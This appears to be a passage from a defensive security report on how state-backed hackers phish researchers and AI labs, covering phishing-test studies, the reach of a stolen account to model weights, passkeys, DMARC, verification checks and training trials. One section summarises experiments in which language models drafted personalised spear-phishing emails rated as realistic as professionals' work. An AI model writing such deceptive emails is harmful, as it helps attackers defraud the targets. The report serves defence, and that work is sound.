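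Sharing code and drafts gives hackers a natural way to deliver malware, as the fake security researchers showed. But companies also use shared code, and their engineers install the same packages as a university's. The experts RAND consulted thought that even fairly unskilled hackers could attack through the software a project takes from others, because most AI development relies on open-source code.

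The argument about openness is therefore strongest for the duty to answer strangers and the use of personal devices, which are also the habits a public lab would find hardest to give up.

### Phishing tests on faculty and staff

If academic habits made people easy to fool, professors would do worse in phishing tests than administrators at the same university. In *Experimental Investigation of Demographic Factors Related to Phishing Susceptibility*, Li, Lee and colleagues tested 6,938 faculty and staff at George Mason University in Virginia in late 2018. They sent each person three fake emails over three weeks, posing as an IT help desk, a parcel service and a bank. The university had warned everyone that phishing tests might be coming.

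About 22 per cent clicked on at least one of the emails. Adjunct faculty, who teach on temporary or part-time contracts, were the most likely to click, and hourly-paid staff were the least likely. The researchers reported no significant difference between full-time faculty and the remaining staff. Adjuncts were older on average, and people over 59 clicked more, but adjuncts were still more likely to fall for the help-desk email after the researchers controlled for age. Perhaps someone who is rarely on campus doesn't know what a real help-desk message looks like.

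Technical knowledge didn't seem to help, since employees of the engineering and science colleges were no less likely to click than those in other departments. This is bad news for AI labs that expect their staff to be naturally careful, and it fits the case of the security researchers who ran North Korean malware.

The help-desk email fooled 11.9 per cent of recipients, the parcel email 9.4 per cent and the bank email 6.1 per cent. Li and colleagues suggest that university employees pay more attention to emails related to their work. By that reasoning, an invitation to review a paper might fool professors even more often, but the experiment didn't test such an invitation. The three emails also differed in other ways, such as how suspicious the sender's address looked.

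*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed a larger set of phishing tests, 17 in all, which a large US research university had run on 19,341 faculty and staff between June 2016 and February 2020. On average, 12.5 per cent of recipients clicked on the link and 5.6 per cent reported the email. In the tests that also asked for login details, 3 per cent entered them. Someone who had clicked on one email had a 20 per cent chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9 per cent for someone who hadn't.

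Hydari and colleagues estimate that most of this repeat clicking reflects lasting differences between people. A lab's risk may therefore depend heavily on a few employees. They need not be the most careless, because some jobs involve opening more email under more pressure. The researchers cite earlier evidence that multitasking makes people much worse at spotting phishing, and many academics read email between meetings.

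These tests used generic emails from senders that no scholar would have wanted to impress. None involved a supposed colleague who wrote several friendly messages before sending a link. The results suggest that professors are not unusually careless with ordinary phishing, but they don't show whether professors are unusually vulnerable to someone posing as another professor.

### The case against blaming openness

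Hackers also target private labs, as in the emails to OpenAI's staff and the malicious coding tests for AI developers, so moving researchers from a university to a company would not put them out of reach. Experts in the RAND study thought that even an amateur with a few days and $1,000 could plausibly use social engineering (manipulating people) against an AI developer.

Openness also makes it easier to check who sent a message, as Alex Engler did by asking others in his field. Researchers can look up a colleague's phone number on a university website and check whether a conference exists and who is scheduled to speak. People who work on confidential projects have fewer colleagues to consult, and a request for secrecy may not seem strange to them.

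There is some evidence that talking to colleagues helps. The University of Virginia news article *Study* describes an experiment in which employees of a large university's finance division received simulated phishing emails during their normal work. The researchers linked a more social workplace to fewer successful scams. This result may not apply to scholars, and friendlier offices may differ in other ways, but it fits what happened to Engler and at Human Rights Watch, where one employee's report led investigators to many other targets.

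The known cases may also exaggerate how vulnerable researchers are. Hackers interested in US policy towards China will write to the people who study it, however careful those people are. Victims such as Keir Giles have described their experiences publicly, whereas a company may prefer to keep an intrusion quiet. A list of published cases will therefore contain many academics even if they are no easier to fool than anyone else.

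Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of open and closed AI labs, which would settle much of this. *Testing the effectiveness of tailored phishing techniques in industry and academia* comes closer than most work, with a field experiment on 747 employees of a university and a large international consultancy. It tested whether well-known persuasion techniques still matter when an attacker tailors the email to the target. Even a large gap between the two organisations wouldn't show that openness caused it, since a consultancy and a university also differ in their staff, training and software.

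On present evidence, openness makes it easier for hackers to find researchers and start a conversation, but it hasn't been shown to make attacks more likely to succeed. A better reason to worry about public labs is that they depend on visitors, shared machines and outside partners, which leaves them fewer ways to limit the damage from an attack.

### AI-written spear-phishing

Language models could let attackers write to many people and still personalize each message. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation* describes an early experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to draft spear-phishing messages to 600 members of the British Parliament, using public information about each politician. The experiment showed that a model could do both the background reading and the writing, but it did not show whether the politicians would have believed the messages.

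The same paper summarises a test on 9,000 people at a large university who did receive such emails. Emails written by a language model worked as well as those written by communications professionals. The professionals are a reasonable standard because they know how to get people to read an email, though they may have no experience of deceiving them. The emails appeared to come from inside the university, an advantage that a hacker would need a stolen account or a good forgery to match.

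*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), a more recent study, compared how realistic two sets of phishing emails seemed to readers. One group rated emails that a language model had written using people's public social media posts. Another group, with similar knowledge of phishing, rated examples from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body that collects phishing reports. The language-model emails scored higher for realism on average, 4.17 against 3.77.

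Across 35 AI-written emails, the more personal an email seemed, the less suspicious readers found it. The correlation was −0.49, on a scale where −1 means the two move in exactly opposite directions and 0 means they are unrelated. Emails from senders who seemed credible were also less suspicious (−0.44). Both correlations are moderate, and they don't prove that personal details caused readers to relax. The study also measured the opinions of people who were paying attention to the emails because they were rating them, and they might behave quite differently with a full inbox.

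The experiments fit the view that AI can write a convincing opening email cheaply. They provide much less evidence about the later stages of the attacks in the table, many of which depended on a conversation. Kimsuky and Charming Kitten had to answer questions, react to suspicion and sometimes change the plan halfway through. A model can presumably draft those replies too, which could let hackers keep up far more conversations than a human team could manage. The success rate of a single email wouldn't show how well that works.

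### How small chances add up

A lab can be at high risk even if each member of staff is unlikely to be fooled. Suppose an attacker writes to *n* people and each has the same chance *p* of giving up a login. Each person resists with probability 1 − *p*. If the outcomes are independent, all of them resist with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one person falls for it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

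The table applies this formula to a small team, a research group and a medium-sized lab.

| Chance per person | 5 people | 20 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 3% | 14% | 46% | 95% |
| 8% | 34% | 81% | over 99% |

The 8 per cent is the Mabna hackers' success rate, and the 3 per cent is roughly the share of university employees who entered their login details in the tests that Hydari and colleagues analysed. To keep the chance that anyone in a group of 20 gives up a password below 5 per cent, each person's chance would have to be below about 0.26 per cent, or one in 390. None of the tests described here produced a rate close to that. A lab therefore has to assume that somebody will eventually give up a password.

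The 8 per cent may not apply to an AI lab today. The Mabna hackers collected their passwords between 2013 and 2017, when a password alone was more often enough to open an account. The figure is also a rate per account, not per email. If each email had a 3 per cent chance of success, three emails to the same person would have an almost 9 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, so the two rates may be closer than they look.

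A tailored approach could do better or worse. The hackers can choose a more convincing persona and adapt to the target's replies, which should help them. But a longer conversation gives the target more time to notice a mistake, and a specialist may know the person the hackers are impersonating. The Human Rights Watch case is too small to show whether tailoring helps the hackers overall.

People's chances of being fooled also vary and depend on one another. If two people in a group of 20 each have an 80 per cent chance of falling for an email and the other 18 have none, the average is still 8 per cent, but the attacker's chance of fooling at least one person is 96 per cent, up from 81 per cent when everyone's chance is the same. An attacker who takes over one account can email the owner's colleagues from it, which should raise their risk. But one person who recognises the attack can warn the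 rest.

The same formula gives the chance of that warning. If each of 20 people has a 5.6 per cent chance of reporting a suspicious email, the rate in Hydari and colleagues' data, there is a 69 per cent chance that at least one of them will, compared with the 46 per cent chance that somebody enters a password. The comparison slightly favours the lab, because a report is useful only if someone acts on it in time, and few people would report a polite first email with no link.

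### What one account at a lab may reach

A mailbox stolen from a public AI lab could include test results for unreleased models. These might be particularly useful to a foreign government because they could show how capable a rival's next model is, or which of its safeguards fail and how.

Many institutions use single sign-on, which lets people reach several services with one login. Depending on the lab's setup, the session that opens the account might also open shared files, code and internal chat. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that AI developers' most valuable ideas are spread across so many systems that one set of stolen credentials may give access to several of them. They list email attachments, chat logs, abandoned code and unfinished papers among the places where sensitive material builds up.

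A lab's computing cluster, the machines on which it trains and tests its models, often has a separate login. Hackers who break into a researcher's mailbox wouldn't necessarily get into the cluster, but the mailbox might help them do so. They could search it for passwords and access keys that people have sent one another, or pose as the account's owner and ask the administrators for help. Secrets also turn up in code. According to figures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues quote, 5.5 out of every 1,000 changes that developers save to the code-sharing site GitHub contain an unprotected password or key.

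The cluster may hold model weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves. RAND (2024) treats weights as the most important thing to protect because they are the product of everything that went into building the model. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids those costs and needs only enough computing power to run the model and a description of its structure, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. The thief can then use the model without restrictions or monitoring.

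This matters less for labs that publish their models' weights, as many public labs do. RAND notes that there is no point in guarding a particular copy of a model that anyone can download. The weights of the largest models also take up terabytes, so a lab is more likely to notice someone copying them than someone copying emails. A university's own models are usually much smaller and would be quicker to steal, but also less valuable.

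Models shared by partner companies are a bigger concern. A government institute or university group may get early access to a company's model to test it. If testers can use the model only over the internet, a hacker with a tester's account could query it but couldn't simply copy its weights. That access might still be valuable if the model is unreleased or has weaker safeguards than the public version. If the company has given the lab the weights, a hacker could steal them from whichever organisation has weaker security.

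Hackers may not need to steal files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are mainly concerned with what they call algorithmic insights, meaning techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. They report that between 2012 and 2023, such techniques halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A researcher can reveal one in a short conversation, so elicitation works for technical secrets as well as political opinions. The experts at the workshop considered this kind of human contact the most serious threat.

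A public lab has an advantage because it publishes most of its techniques, so they are secret only until the paper appears. But unpublished ideas are the ones researchers most enjoy discussing at conferences, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that people may not know which details are sensitive.

A public lab would have to become a different kind of institution to protect itself fully against a well-resourced state. RAND's fourth level of security is meant to stop most ordinary operations by leading state-backed groups, which might use the equivalent of 100 specialists working for a year with a $10 million budget. This level includes networks cut off from the internet, strict rules on foreign travel and reviews of what staff publish. A university could hardly impose all of these measures on its researchers, so it might do better to keep the most valuable models off its own machines.

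No public case appears to show anyone stealing a leading model's weights by impersonating a researcher, journalist or official. RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly. It cited models from Meta and the French company Mistral, and did not blame phishing for either leak. The closest case is the attack on OpenAI's staff, which the company says failed.

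The lack of a known case is not very reassuring, since a lab might not notice such a theft or might keep it secret. But hackers who want a model's abilities don't have to deceive the people who built it if they can learn enough from the model through distillation. The White House accuses China of distilling American models, and its memo alleged that this involved tens of thousands of proxy accounts, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*.

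## Technical defences: login keys, account settings and email authentication

Someone at a large enough lab will probably type a password into a fake login page eventually. The most useful technical defences are therefore those that still work after hackers have fooled someone. The table ranks them by strength of evidence.

| Defence | What it can stop | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Passkey or security key | Sign-ins with details taken from a false page | Analysis of the design, a small part of a Google study and a real attack on a company |
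| Texted code or app prompt | Password guessing and much ordinary phishing, but not a relay | A large Google study, now dated |
| Enforced DMARC | Email forged from an organisation's exact domain | Real Kimsuky emails that arrived because nobody enforced it |
| Blocking app-specific passwords, device codes and unapproved apps | Access that the target grants by mistake | Known attacks that needed them, but no measured success rate |
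| Isolated files and managed devices | Malware | Individual cases |
| Keeping models out of reach of email accounts | The step from a stolen mailbox to a lab's most valuable systems | Mostly reasoning |

### Why a false page gets nothing from a login key

A passkey is usually stored on a phone or computer, and a security key is a small device that the owner plugs in or taps, but they work in much the same way. When someone registers with a website, the device creates a pair of linked keys for that site alone. The site receives the public key, and the private key stays on the device or, with some passkeys, in the owner's cloud storage. The device signs data with the private key, and the site can check the signature with the public key but can't forge one.

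At each sign-in, the site sends a fresh piece of random data, called a challenge. The owner approves the request, often with a fingerprint or PIN, and the device signs the challenge. An attacker might try to relay this exchange through a fake page that the target fully believes is real.

1. The target opens the attacker's page and chooses to sign in with a passkey. The attacker's server starts a sign-in at the genuine site.
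2. The genuine site sends a challenge, and the attacker's server passes it to the target's browser.
3. The browser checks which domain it is really connected to, which is the attacker's. It doesn't let a page on that domain ask for a key that belongs to another one.
4. The device has no key for the attacker's domain, so it signs nothing.
5. The attacker has no signature to send to the genuine site, and the sign-in fails.

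As a further safeguard, the signed data includes the address of the page that requested it, so the genuine site would reject a signature made for the fake site.

NIST, the US standards agency, defines phishing resistance as protection that doesn't rely on the user's vigilance. Under its guidelines, any code that a person types in therefore doesn't qualify as phishing-resistant.

TA419's fake browser window would have failed against an account that accepted only a passkey. The hackers could display any address inside the page, but the browser checks the passkey against the address of the site it is connected to. The same check prevents the passkey from working on a domain that differs from the real one by a single similar-looking letter.

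In *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*, Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026) looked for ways to defeat the technology behind passkeys and tested two of them. One attack used a false page to get a signature, but they first had to make the victim's computer trust a false security certificate, which takes malware or physical access. Every attack they found on the key itself required a compromised device or an attacker close to the victim. They concluded that it is largely justified to call passkeys phishing-resistant.

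### Google's 2019 study and an attack on Cloudflare

*Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known measurements, which are from 2018. It covers hijackers who were asked for further proof of identity when they tried to enter Google accounts. The sample of targeted attacks was small, with 453 such requests on 214 accounts. The table gives the share of requests that the hijackers failed to pass, with the margin of error in brackets.

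| Proof requested | Ordinary phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Texted code | 96% (±1) | 76% (±6) |
| Prompt on a phone | 99% (±1) | 90% (±9) |
| Security key | 100% (±28) | Both of two attempts |

Prompts probably did better than texted codes because they showed the location and type of device behind the sign-in. Someone in London who sees a request from another country has a reason to refuse it.

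These rates are per request, but hijackers could try again, and this sometimes worked. Successful targeted attacks took up to nine requests. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who faced three requests for a texted code would have a 56 per cent chance of passing at least one, and one who faced three prompts would have a 27 per cent chance. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker who has worked out how to get one code can probably get another.

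The study's result for security keys is much weaker than it looks, because it rests on only two attacks. A defence that worked half the time would have a one in four chance of stopping both. *New research*, Google's own summary of the study (Thomas and Moscicki, 2019), correctly reported that no user who relied exclusively on security keys fell for targeted phishing. The stronger reason to trust keys is that they are designed to give a false page nothing it can use.

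It is also unclear how many of the targeted attackers were spies. Thomas and Moscicki describe criminals who charged about $750 to break into one account, posed as colleagues or government officials and sometimes kept trying for over a month. Their methods resemble those of the state groups, but a government can spend far more on one professor.

In July 2022, a phishing attack tested the security keys used at the internet company Cloudflare. Within a minute, at least 76 employees received texts linking to a copy of the company's sign-in page. Cloudflare (2022) reported that three of them entered their passwords. The page immediately sent each password to the attackers. It was also built to ask for a code from an authenticator app, which the attackers could have used before it expired.

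Cloudflare's staff had no such codes, because the company required a physical security key for every application. The attackers tried the correct passwords on the real site but couldn't get any further. Twilio suffered a break-in at around the same time, after what Cloudflare considered a very similar attack.

About 4 per cent of the known recipients gave up a password, close to the 3 per cent in the university tests that Hydari and colleagues analysed. Cloudflare sells security products, so it had a commercial reason to publicise its success, but it published a detailed timeline and admitted that some of its staff fell for the message. It did not identify the attackers. The case is good evidence that keys work even after people make a mistake, although it comes from one company whose technical staff could enforce their use everywhere.

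### What the 99 per cent figure means

Any second factor is much better than none. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) reports that multifactor login can block over 99 per cent of identity-based attacks. A university might conclude that texted codes are good enough.

A second factor that blocks most attacks can still fail to protect researchers whom a state has singled out. According to the security company SOCRadar, over 97 per cent of the identity attacks in Microsoft's data from early 2025 were attempts to guess passwords. Relays, stolen sessions and several other advanced methods together made up less than 3 per cent. A second factor that stopped all the guessing and none of the relays would still block more than 97 per cent of attacks, so the overall block rate is almost no guide to how well it stops the kind of attack that TA419 used.

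Relays are no longer rare in absolute terms. Daily Security Review's *Microsoft* reports that one campaign targeted 35,000 users at 13,000 organisations over three days in April 2026, and bypassed second factors by stealing sessions. Because criminals can now run relays on this scale, Google's 2018 rates for codes and prompts probably overstate how well those methods protect accounts today. Microsoft's latest annual security report (2026) still counts phishing-resistant login among the best safeguards.

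### Ways around the key

The simplest way for an attacker to get past a passkey is to have the victim sign in without it. A fake login page can leave out the passkey option, or show an error and ask for a password instead. Berladskyy and Aßmuth rate this attack as easy because the victim only has to believe that passkeys aren't working. If the real site still accepts a password and a texted code, the attacker can relay those to it.

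Many organisations that use passkeys still use passwords as well. Arslan (2026), writing for a security company in *Passkey Attacks*, reports that 68 per cent of organisations use passkeys and 28 per cent have fully abandoned passwords. A lab gets most of the benefit of passkeys only when it stops accepting weaker ways to log in. Attackers can also get in through a helpdesk that resets the login of anyone who sounds like a locked-out professor.

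Removing the alternatives to security keys can lock people out of their accounts, because they lose their keys or leave them at home. In the Google study, users with a second factor completed only 67 per cent of requests for a security key, compared with 82 per cent of requests for a texted code. Nearly everyone who tried to use a key succeeded, so the main difficulty was probably having it to hand. Giving each researcher a second key to store somewhere safe is better than keeping texted codes as a backup for everyone.

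An attacker who gets in through a weaker login method may also add their own passkey. Townsend (2026), in *New Phishing Toolkit Uses Passkeys to Maintain Access After Password Resets*, reports that criminals can now buy or otherwise obtain software that does this. The attacker's passkey keeps working after the owner changes the password and cancels every active session, the two steps that victims of a relay most need to take. Anyone recovering an account should therefore also check its list of passkeys and delete any they don't recognise. Sites could make this attack harder by requiring an existing passkey before accepting a new one.

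*Pass the Passkey* (Olshtein, 2026) found that some websites don't confirm that the owner unlocked the passkey with a fingerprint, PIN or similar check. On those sites, the passkey proves only that somebody has the device, which reduces two factors to one. This is a smaller worry for most researchers, since a hacker in another country doesn't usually have the target's phone.

### Settings for people at high risk

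A login key also doesn't protect a target who signs in at the genuine site and then grants the hackers access. Preventing this requires the right account settings, which providers sometimes bundle into a programme for people at high risk.

The best known is Google's free Advanced Protection Program. It requires a passkey or security key, limits which outside apps can read email and files, and makes accounts harder to recover, so that an attacker can't easily pose as an owner who has lost a key. It also blocks app-specific passwords like the ones Keir Giles sent to hackers.

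Thomas and Moscicki recommend the programme to journalists, activists, business leaders and political campaign teams. They don't mention researchers, but a scholar who writes about Russia or AI export controls faces much the same attackers. The evidence for the programme comes mostly from the evidence for security keys and from attacks, like the one on Giles, that its other limits would have blocked. The main drawback is that some outside mail programs and research tools may stop working with the account.

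A programme that a professor joins with a personal account doesn't protect their work account. The university's administrators have to choose the settings for that one. On Microsoft 365, they can require approval before a new app gets access to anyone's mailbox, switch off old sign-in methods that don't support a second factor, and block device codes, which Russian hackers have disguised as codes for joining a meeting.

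An AI lab may find it difficult to give up device codes, because researchers sometimes use them to sign in from a remote server that has no browser, as is common on a computing cluster. The lab could instead block the codes for everyone except the people and machines that need them. This would rarely affect policy and administrative staff.

### DMARC and the 2024 advisory

The defences so far protect the person who receives the email. DMARC also protects recipients, in this case from email that falsely claims to come from an organisation's domain, but only that organisation can switch it on. A think tank that neglects DMARC therefore mainly endangers the scholars who trust its name. Dark Reading's *DPRK's Kimsuky APT Abuses Weak DMARC Policies, Feds Warn* (2024) suggests that this is partly why organisations overlook it.

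Email was not designed to prove who sent it, and a sender can write almost anything in the "From" line. Two older checks help. One looks up whether the sending server has permission to send mail for a domain, and the other verifies a digital signature that the domain's mail system added. But either check can succeed for a domain that the reader never sees. DMARC requires at least one of them to succeed for the domain in the "From" line, and lets that domain's owner publish one of three instructions for mail that fails:

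- *None*: deliver it as usual.
- *Quarantine*: treat it as probable spam.
- *Reject*: block it.

In May 2024, the FBI, the State Department and the National Security Agency warned that Kimsuky was exploiting organisations that had no DMARC policy or had set theirs to "none". The FBI's *North Korean Actors Exploit Weak DMARC Security Policies to Mask Spearphishing Efforts* (2024) includes two real emails with the technical records that show how they got through.

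The first email, dated 1 January 2024, invited an expert to give a keynote address on US policy towards North Korea for a $500 fee. It seemed to come from a real think tank's address, but the hackers had sent it through a university's mail system that they had apparently broken into. Both older checks passed because the university's server was authorised to send the university's mail. DMARC failed because the "From" line named the think tank, not the university. But the think tank had set its DMARC policy to "none", so the email still reached the expert's inbox.

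In the second email, from November 2023, the hackers posed as a journalist and forged the address of the journalist's real employer, which had no DMARC policy. They asked the expert to reply to a personal account, saying the work account would soon be temporarily blocked. They had to redirect replies because they could forge the employer's address but couldn't read mail sent to it. In the first email, they did this with a hidden instruction that sent replies to an address they controlled.

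The agencies recommend setting the DMARC policy to "quarantine" or "reject". A university can change the setting in minutes, but may need months to find out which legitimate emails it would disrupt. Departments often send newsletters, surveys and event invitations through outside companies, and a strict policy may block these messages if nobody has configured those services correctly. The agencies also suggest asking mail providers for regular reports on messages that use the domain, so that an organisation can identify its legitimate senders before it starts blocking others.

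The advisory gives no figures for how many universities and think tanks enforce DMARC, but each institution's policy is public and anyone can look it up. It is worth checking for any prestigious lab.

DMARC can confirm which domain sent a message, but not who wrote it or whether the domain is the one the reader had in mind. Impersonators therefore have several ways around it, even when it is set up perfectly. They can register a domain that resembles a think tank's and give it a valid DMARC policy, so their emails pass. An email from a new Gmail account in a professor's name also passes, because it did come from Gmail. So does an email sent from a professor's hijacked account.

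Email authentication forces hackers to use an address that is at least slightly wrong, which gives a careful reader something to notice. It would have done nothing against the false NK News domain, the supposed SOAS fellow or the woman who claimed to work at the State Department. Because it relies on the reader spotting the wrong address, it helps less than a passkey once somebody has been taken in.

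### Opening files where they can do little harm

Login keys don't stop malware. An attacker who controls a computer may be able to copy a session that its owner opened with a passkey.

Researchers can avoid opening strangers' files directly on their own computers by using a virtual machine or a web-based viewer, which displays a document without running its macros on the computer. Browser isolation similarly runs a web page on a remote server while the researcher views and controls it from their own computer. After the 2022 attack, Cloudflare decided to isolate unfamiliar sites whose addresses contained words such as "Cloudflare". It also planned to restrict or isolate sites on domains less than a day old, because the attackers had registered theirs less than 40 minutes before sending the text messages.

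A waiting period would have caught those attackers but might miss more patient ones. Charming Kitten and Kimsuky can register a domain weeks before they use it, and pages on Google's own service or a hacked university site have reputable addresses from the start. Isolation doesn't stop people from typing a password into a fake page, and malware can sometimes detect a virtual machine, as the North Korean hackers' malware did in 2023. Nobody has measured how much either method reduces successful attacks on researchers.

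A managed device adds another barrier, because the employer decides which programs it can run. The page in the Cloudflare attack was also set up to download a legitimate program for controlling computers remotely. Antivirus software may allow such a program because many technicians use it in their work. Cloudflare said that none of its staff got that far, and that its security software would have blocked the installation. The safest rule is to allow only approved programs, but this would be hard for researchers who write and test their own code. A lab could apply the rule to the computers people use for email and let them test code on separate ones.

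### Keeping the models out of reach of email

A lab can also set up its systems so that an attacker who takes over a mailbox can't use it to reach anything valuable. In its 2026 report, Microsoft says attackers consistently exploit unnecessary privileges and access that never expires, and recommends giving people only the access they need and sharing less by default.

A public AI lab could require a separate login for its computing cluster, with its own security key check, so that an open email session doesn't also give access to the cluster. Administrators could use one account for email and another, on a different machine, for managing the systems that hold model weights. Access keys could expire within hours, so that a hacker who finds one in an old message can't use it. The lab could also refuse to change anyone's access based only on an email, since a hacker may have sent it from a real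 colleague's account.

Reducing the number of people with access can help as much as making each person harder to fool. If each of 20 people has a 3 per cent chance of giving up a login, and every account can reach the weights, the attacker has a 46 per cent chance of getting a login that works. If only three accounts can reach them, the chance falls to 9 per cent. The real improvement would be smaller, because the attacker could still use one of the other 17 accounts to write to those three people. But the attacker would have to fool a second person, and the lab would have another chance to notice.

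This separation has the weakest direct evidence of the defences in the table, because no public case tests it at an AI lab. But the reasoning behind it is simple and applies whichever persona the hackers choose. A university can also separate one cluster more easily than it can secure every professor's laptop.

### What remains open

None of these defences stops hackers from drawing political opinions or technical secrets out of researchers in conversation. They also do little against malware on personal devices, which is presumably why Iranian hackers have asked targets to open a file at home when it wouldn't run at work. A lab can protect its own systems by refusing sign-ins from any computer it doesn't manage, but hackers who have infected a researcher's own laptop could still read their private email, copy any drafts saved on the laptop and listen through its microphone.

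## Human and institutional defences: checking, training, warnings and takedowns

James Elliott, who tracked Kimsuky at Microsoft, told Reuters that emails asking only for an expert's opinion were "really, really hard to stop" and that recipients usually had to spot them themselves (Taipei Times, 2022). Recipients can check who is writing, employers can train their staff, and governments and email providers can issue warnings or go after the hackers. Training is probably the most familiar of these measures, but it has had surprisingly little effect in the best trials.

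### Checking with the supposed sender

A second-channel check means confirming a request with the supposed sender through a contact route found independently of the message. How to do this depends on the request:

- **Interview:** Call the news organisation's main number and ask for the reporter. If the reporter is a freelancer, ask the editor who commissioned the story.
- **Paper or review:** Write to the author or editor at the address on their institution's website.
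- **Conference:** Ask the organisers whether they sent the invitation. Finding the event online isn't enough, because Kimsuky has copied the details of real conferences.
- **Meeting with an official:** Call the department's switchboard.

The contact details in a message can't confirm who sent it. Jenny Town, who directed the North Korea think tank 38 North, told Reuters that impostors had copied her full email signature. Some of them wrote from an address that ended in ".live" instead of ".org".

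A phone call or a conversation in person is a safer way to check a suspicious message than an email. BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported that the former Israeli minister Tzipi Livni received messages from a retired general's real address, which suggested that hackers had taken over his account. Checking the address would have reassured her, and the hackers could have answered any email she sent to it. According to Check Point Research, Livni asked the general about the message when they met, and he said he hadn't sent it.

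If the attackers only want answers, researchers have to check the sender's identity before their first substantial reply. Radio Free Asia's *Unmasking suspected North Korean hackers' tricks* describes a former senior US State Department official who answered questions from someone posing as Han Dukin, one of its reporters. The official contacted the real Han only after no article using his answers appeared.

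Researchers can't phone every stranger who writes to them, so it makes more sense to check who the sender is before sharing unpublished views, opening a file, signing in or changing an account setting.

### How seven targets saw through the approach

Seven targets in the cases described so far escaped in time, and we know roughly how.

| Target | First doubt | What the target did |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel DePetris, 2022 | None | Contacted the real Jenny Town with follow-up questions |
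| Tzipi Livni, 2022 | Repeated requests to use her email password | Asked the general in person |
| Human Rights Watch employee, 2022 | Suspicious WhatsApp messages | Told the security team |
| Keir Giles, 2024 | Unfamiliar address and a locked PDF | Relied on his own judgement |
| Israeli academic, 2025 | A link that asked for a password | Refused to use it |
| Another Israeli academic, 2025 | Not known | Proposed a different meeting link |
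| Alex Engler, 2026 | An email that felt slightly off | Asked others in his field |

Of the seven, only DePetris and Livni asked the supposed sender, though Engler's questions to colleagues served the same purpose. DePetris didn't suspect anything when he contacted Town. He wanted to discuss the article she had supposedly commissioned, and she told him she hadn't asked for one.

This count is badly biased, because people who never check may not know they were targeted. Radio Free Asia could examine 12 suspicious emails only because the recipients had forwarded them. Town said that some analysts had sent impostors full reports or manuscript reviews before realising what had happened, and Microsoft identified several experts who had given Kimsuky information. Nobody has published a count of such people.

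The seven cases therefore show that checks can work, but not how often they do. The better reason to check is that an impostor can't control what the real person says when the target contacts that person independently.

### What training achieved in large trials

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. To find out whether this helps, researchers need to compare trained employees with similar untrained ones.

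*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analyses an eight-month phishing-training experiment in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, a large US healthcare organisation. The organisation sent 19,789 employees one fake phishing email each a month. It randomly assigned them to see one of four kinds of training page when they clicked, or to a control group that saw only an error message.

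The average click rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower among trained employees. The choice of email mattered far more: 1.8 per cent of recipients fell for a message about an Outlook password, while 30.8 per cent fell for one about vacation policy. By the end, 56 per cent of all employees had clicked at least once.

One likely reason for the small effect is that people hardly looked at the training. Over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 per cent of them. Employees who finished an interactive exercise had 19 per cent lower odds of later clicking than those who were shown one but didn't finish it.

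People who choose to finish the interactive exercise may already be more careful, so their better results may not justify making all employees finish it. Ho and colleagues doubt that prior carefulness explains the whole difference, because people who finished a static page did no better. That is reasonable, but an interactive exercise takes more effort and may attract a more conscientious group.

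An earlier experiment had a worse result. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,773 employees of a large company for 15 months. Half were sent to a training page if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password. This group did something dangerous 2,730 times, compared with 2,155 times in the other group. Of the employees who remembered the page and answered a questionnaire, 43 per cent said seeing it had made them feel safe. Some may have thought the company had just protected them from a real attack.

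Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tried to separate the effect of training content from the effect of a reminder. They sent three fake emails to 4,554 employees over six weeks. Some of those who fell for one saw a training page, while others received only an email warning them about further mistakes. The warning worked about as well as the training. In interviews, employees who had repeatedly fallen for the emails generally knew the rules but had been too busy to pay attention.

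*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reports a trial with 12,511 employees of a US financial technology company. The click rate was 10.5 per cent among trained employees and 9.8 per cent among untrained ones, not a significant difference. However, the untrained group had only 462 people. By a rough calculation, the result is compatible with anything from a benefit of 2 percentage points to a harm of 3.5, so it doesn't contradict the small improvement in San Diego.

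Companies that sell training report much larger effects. Based on 42 million simulated attacks, KnowBe4 (2026) says a year of consistent training can reduce susceptibility by 79 per cent. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a 52 per cent reduction within six to eight months.

Both figures describe changes over time, which can have causes other than training, so the randomised trials are better evidence. The later emails may be easier to spot, or staff may learn to recognise the tests. At UC San Diego Health, replacing the vacation email with the Outlook one would have cut clicks by 94 per cent without any training. KnowBe4 also supplied the annual security course there, and Ho and colleagues found no link between how recently employees had taken it and how often they clicked.

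The most useful finding for a lab is probably that a short reminder can work as well as a lesson. A reminder also costs little and can describe the pretexts hackers are currently using.

### Are reports a better measure than clicks?

Sophos' *Phake phishing phundamental or pholly* argues that employers should worry less about how many people click on a phishing email and more about how many report it. No employer will get clicks down to zero, but one report can alert the security team and protect everyone else.

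Results from the company studied by Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun give this argument some support. About 10 per cent of the reports of fake emails arrived within five minutes, and 30 to 40 per cent within half an hour. Automatic sorting left the IT department with only about 1.5 reports a day to handle by hand, although more than 21,000 people had the reporting button. In the last five months of the study, employees' reports led the researchers to 252 real phishing campaigns.

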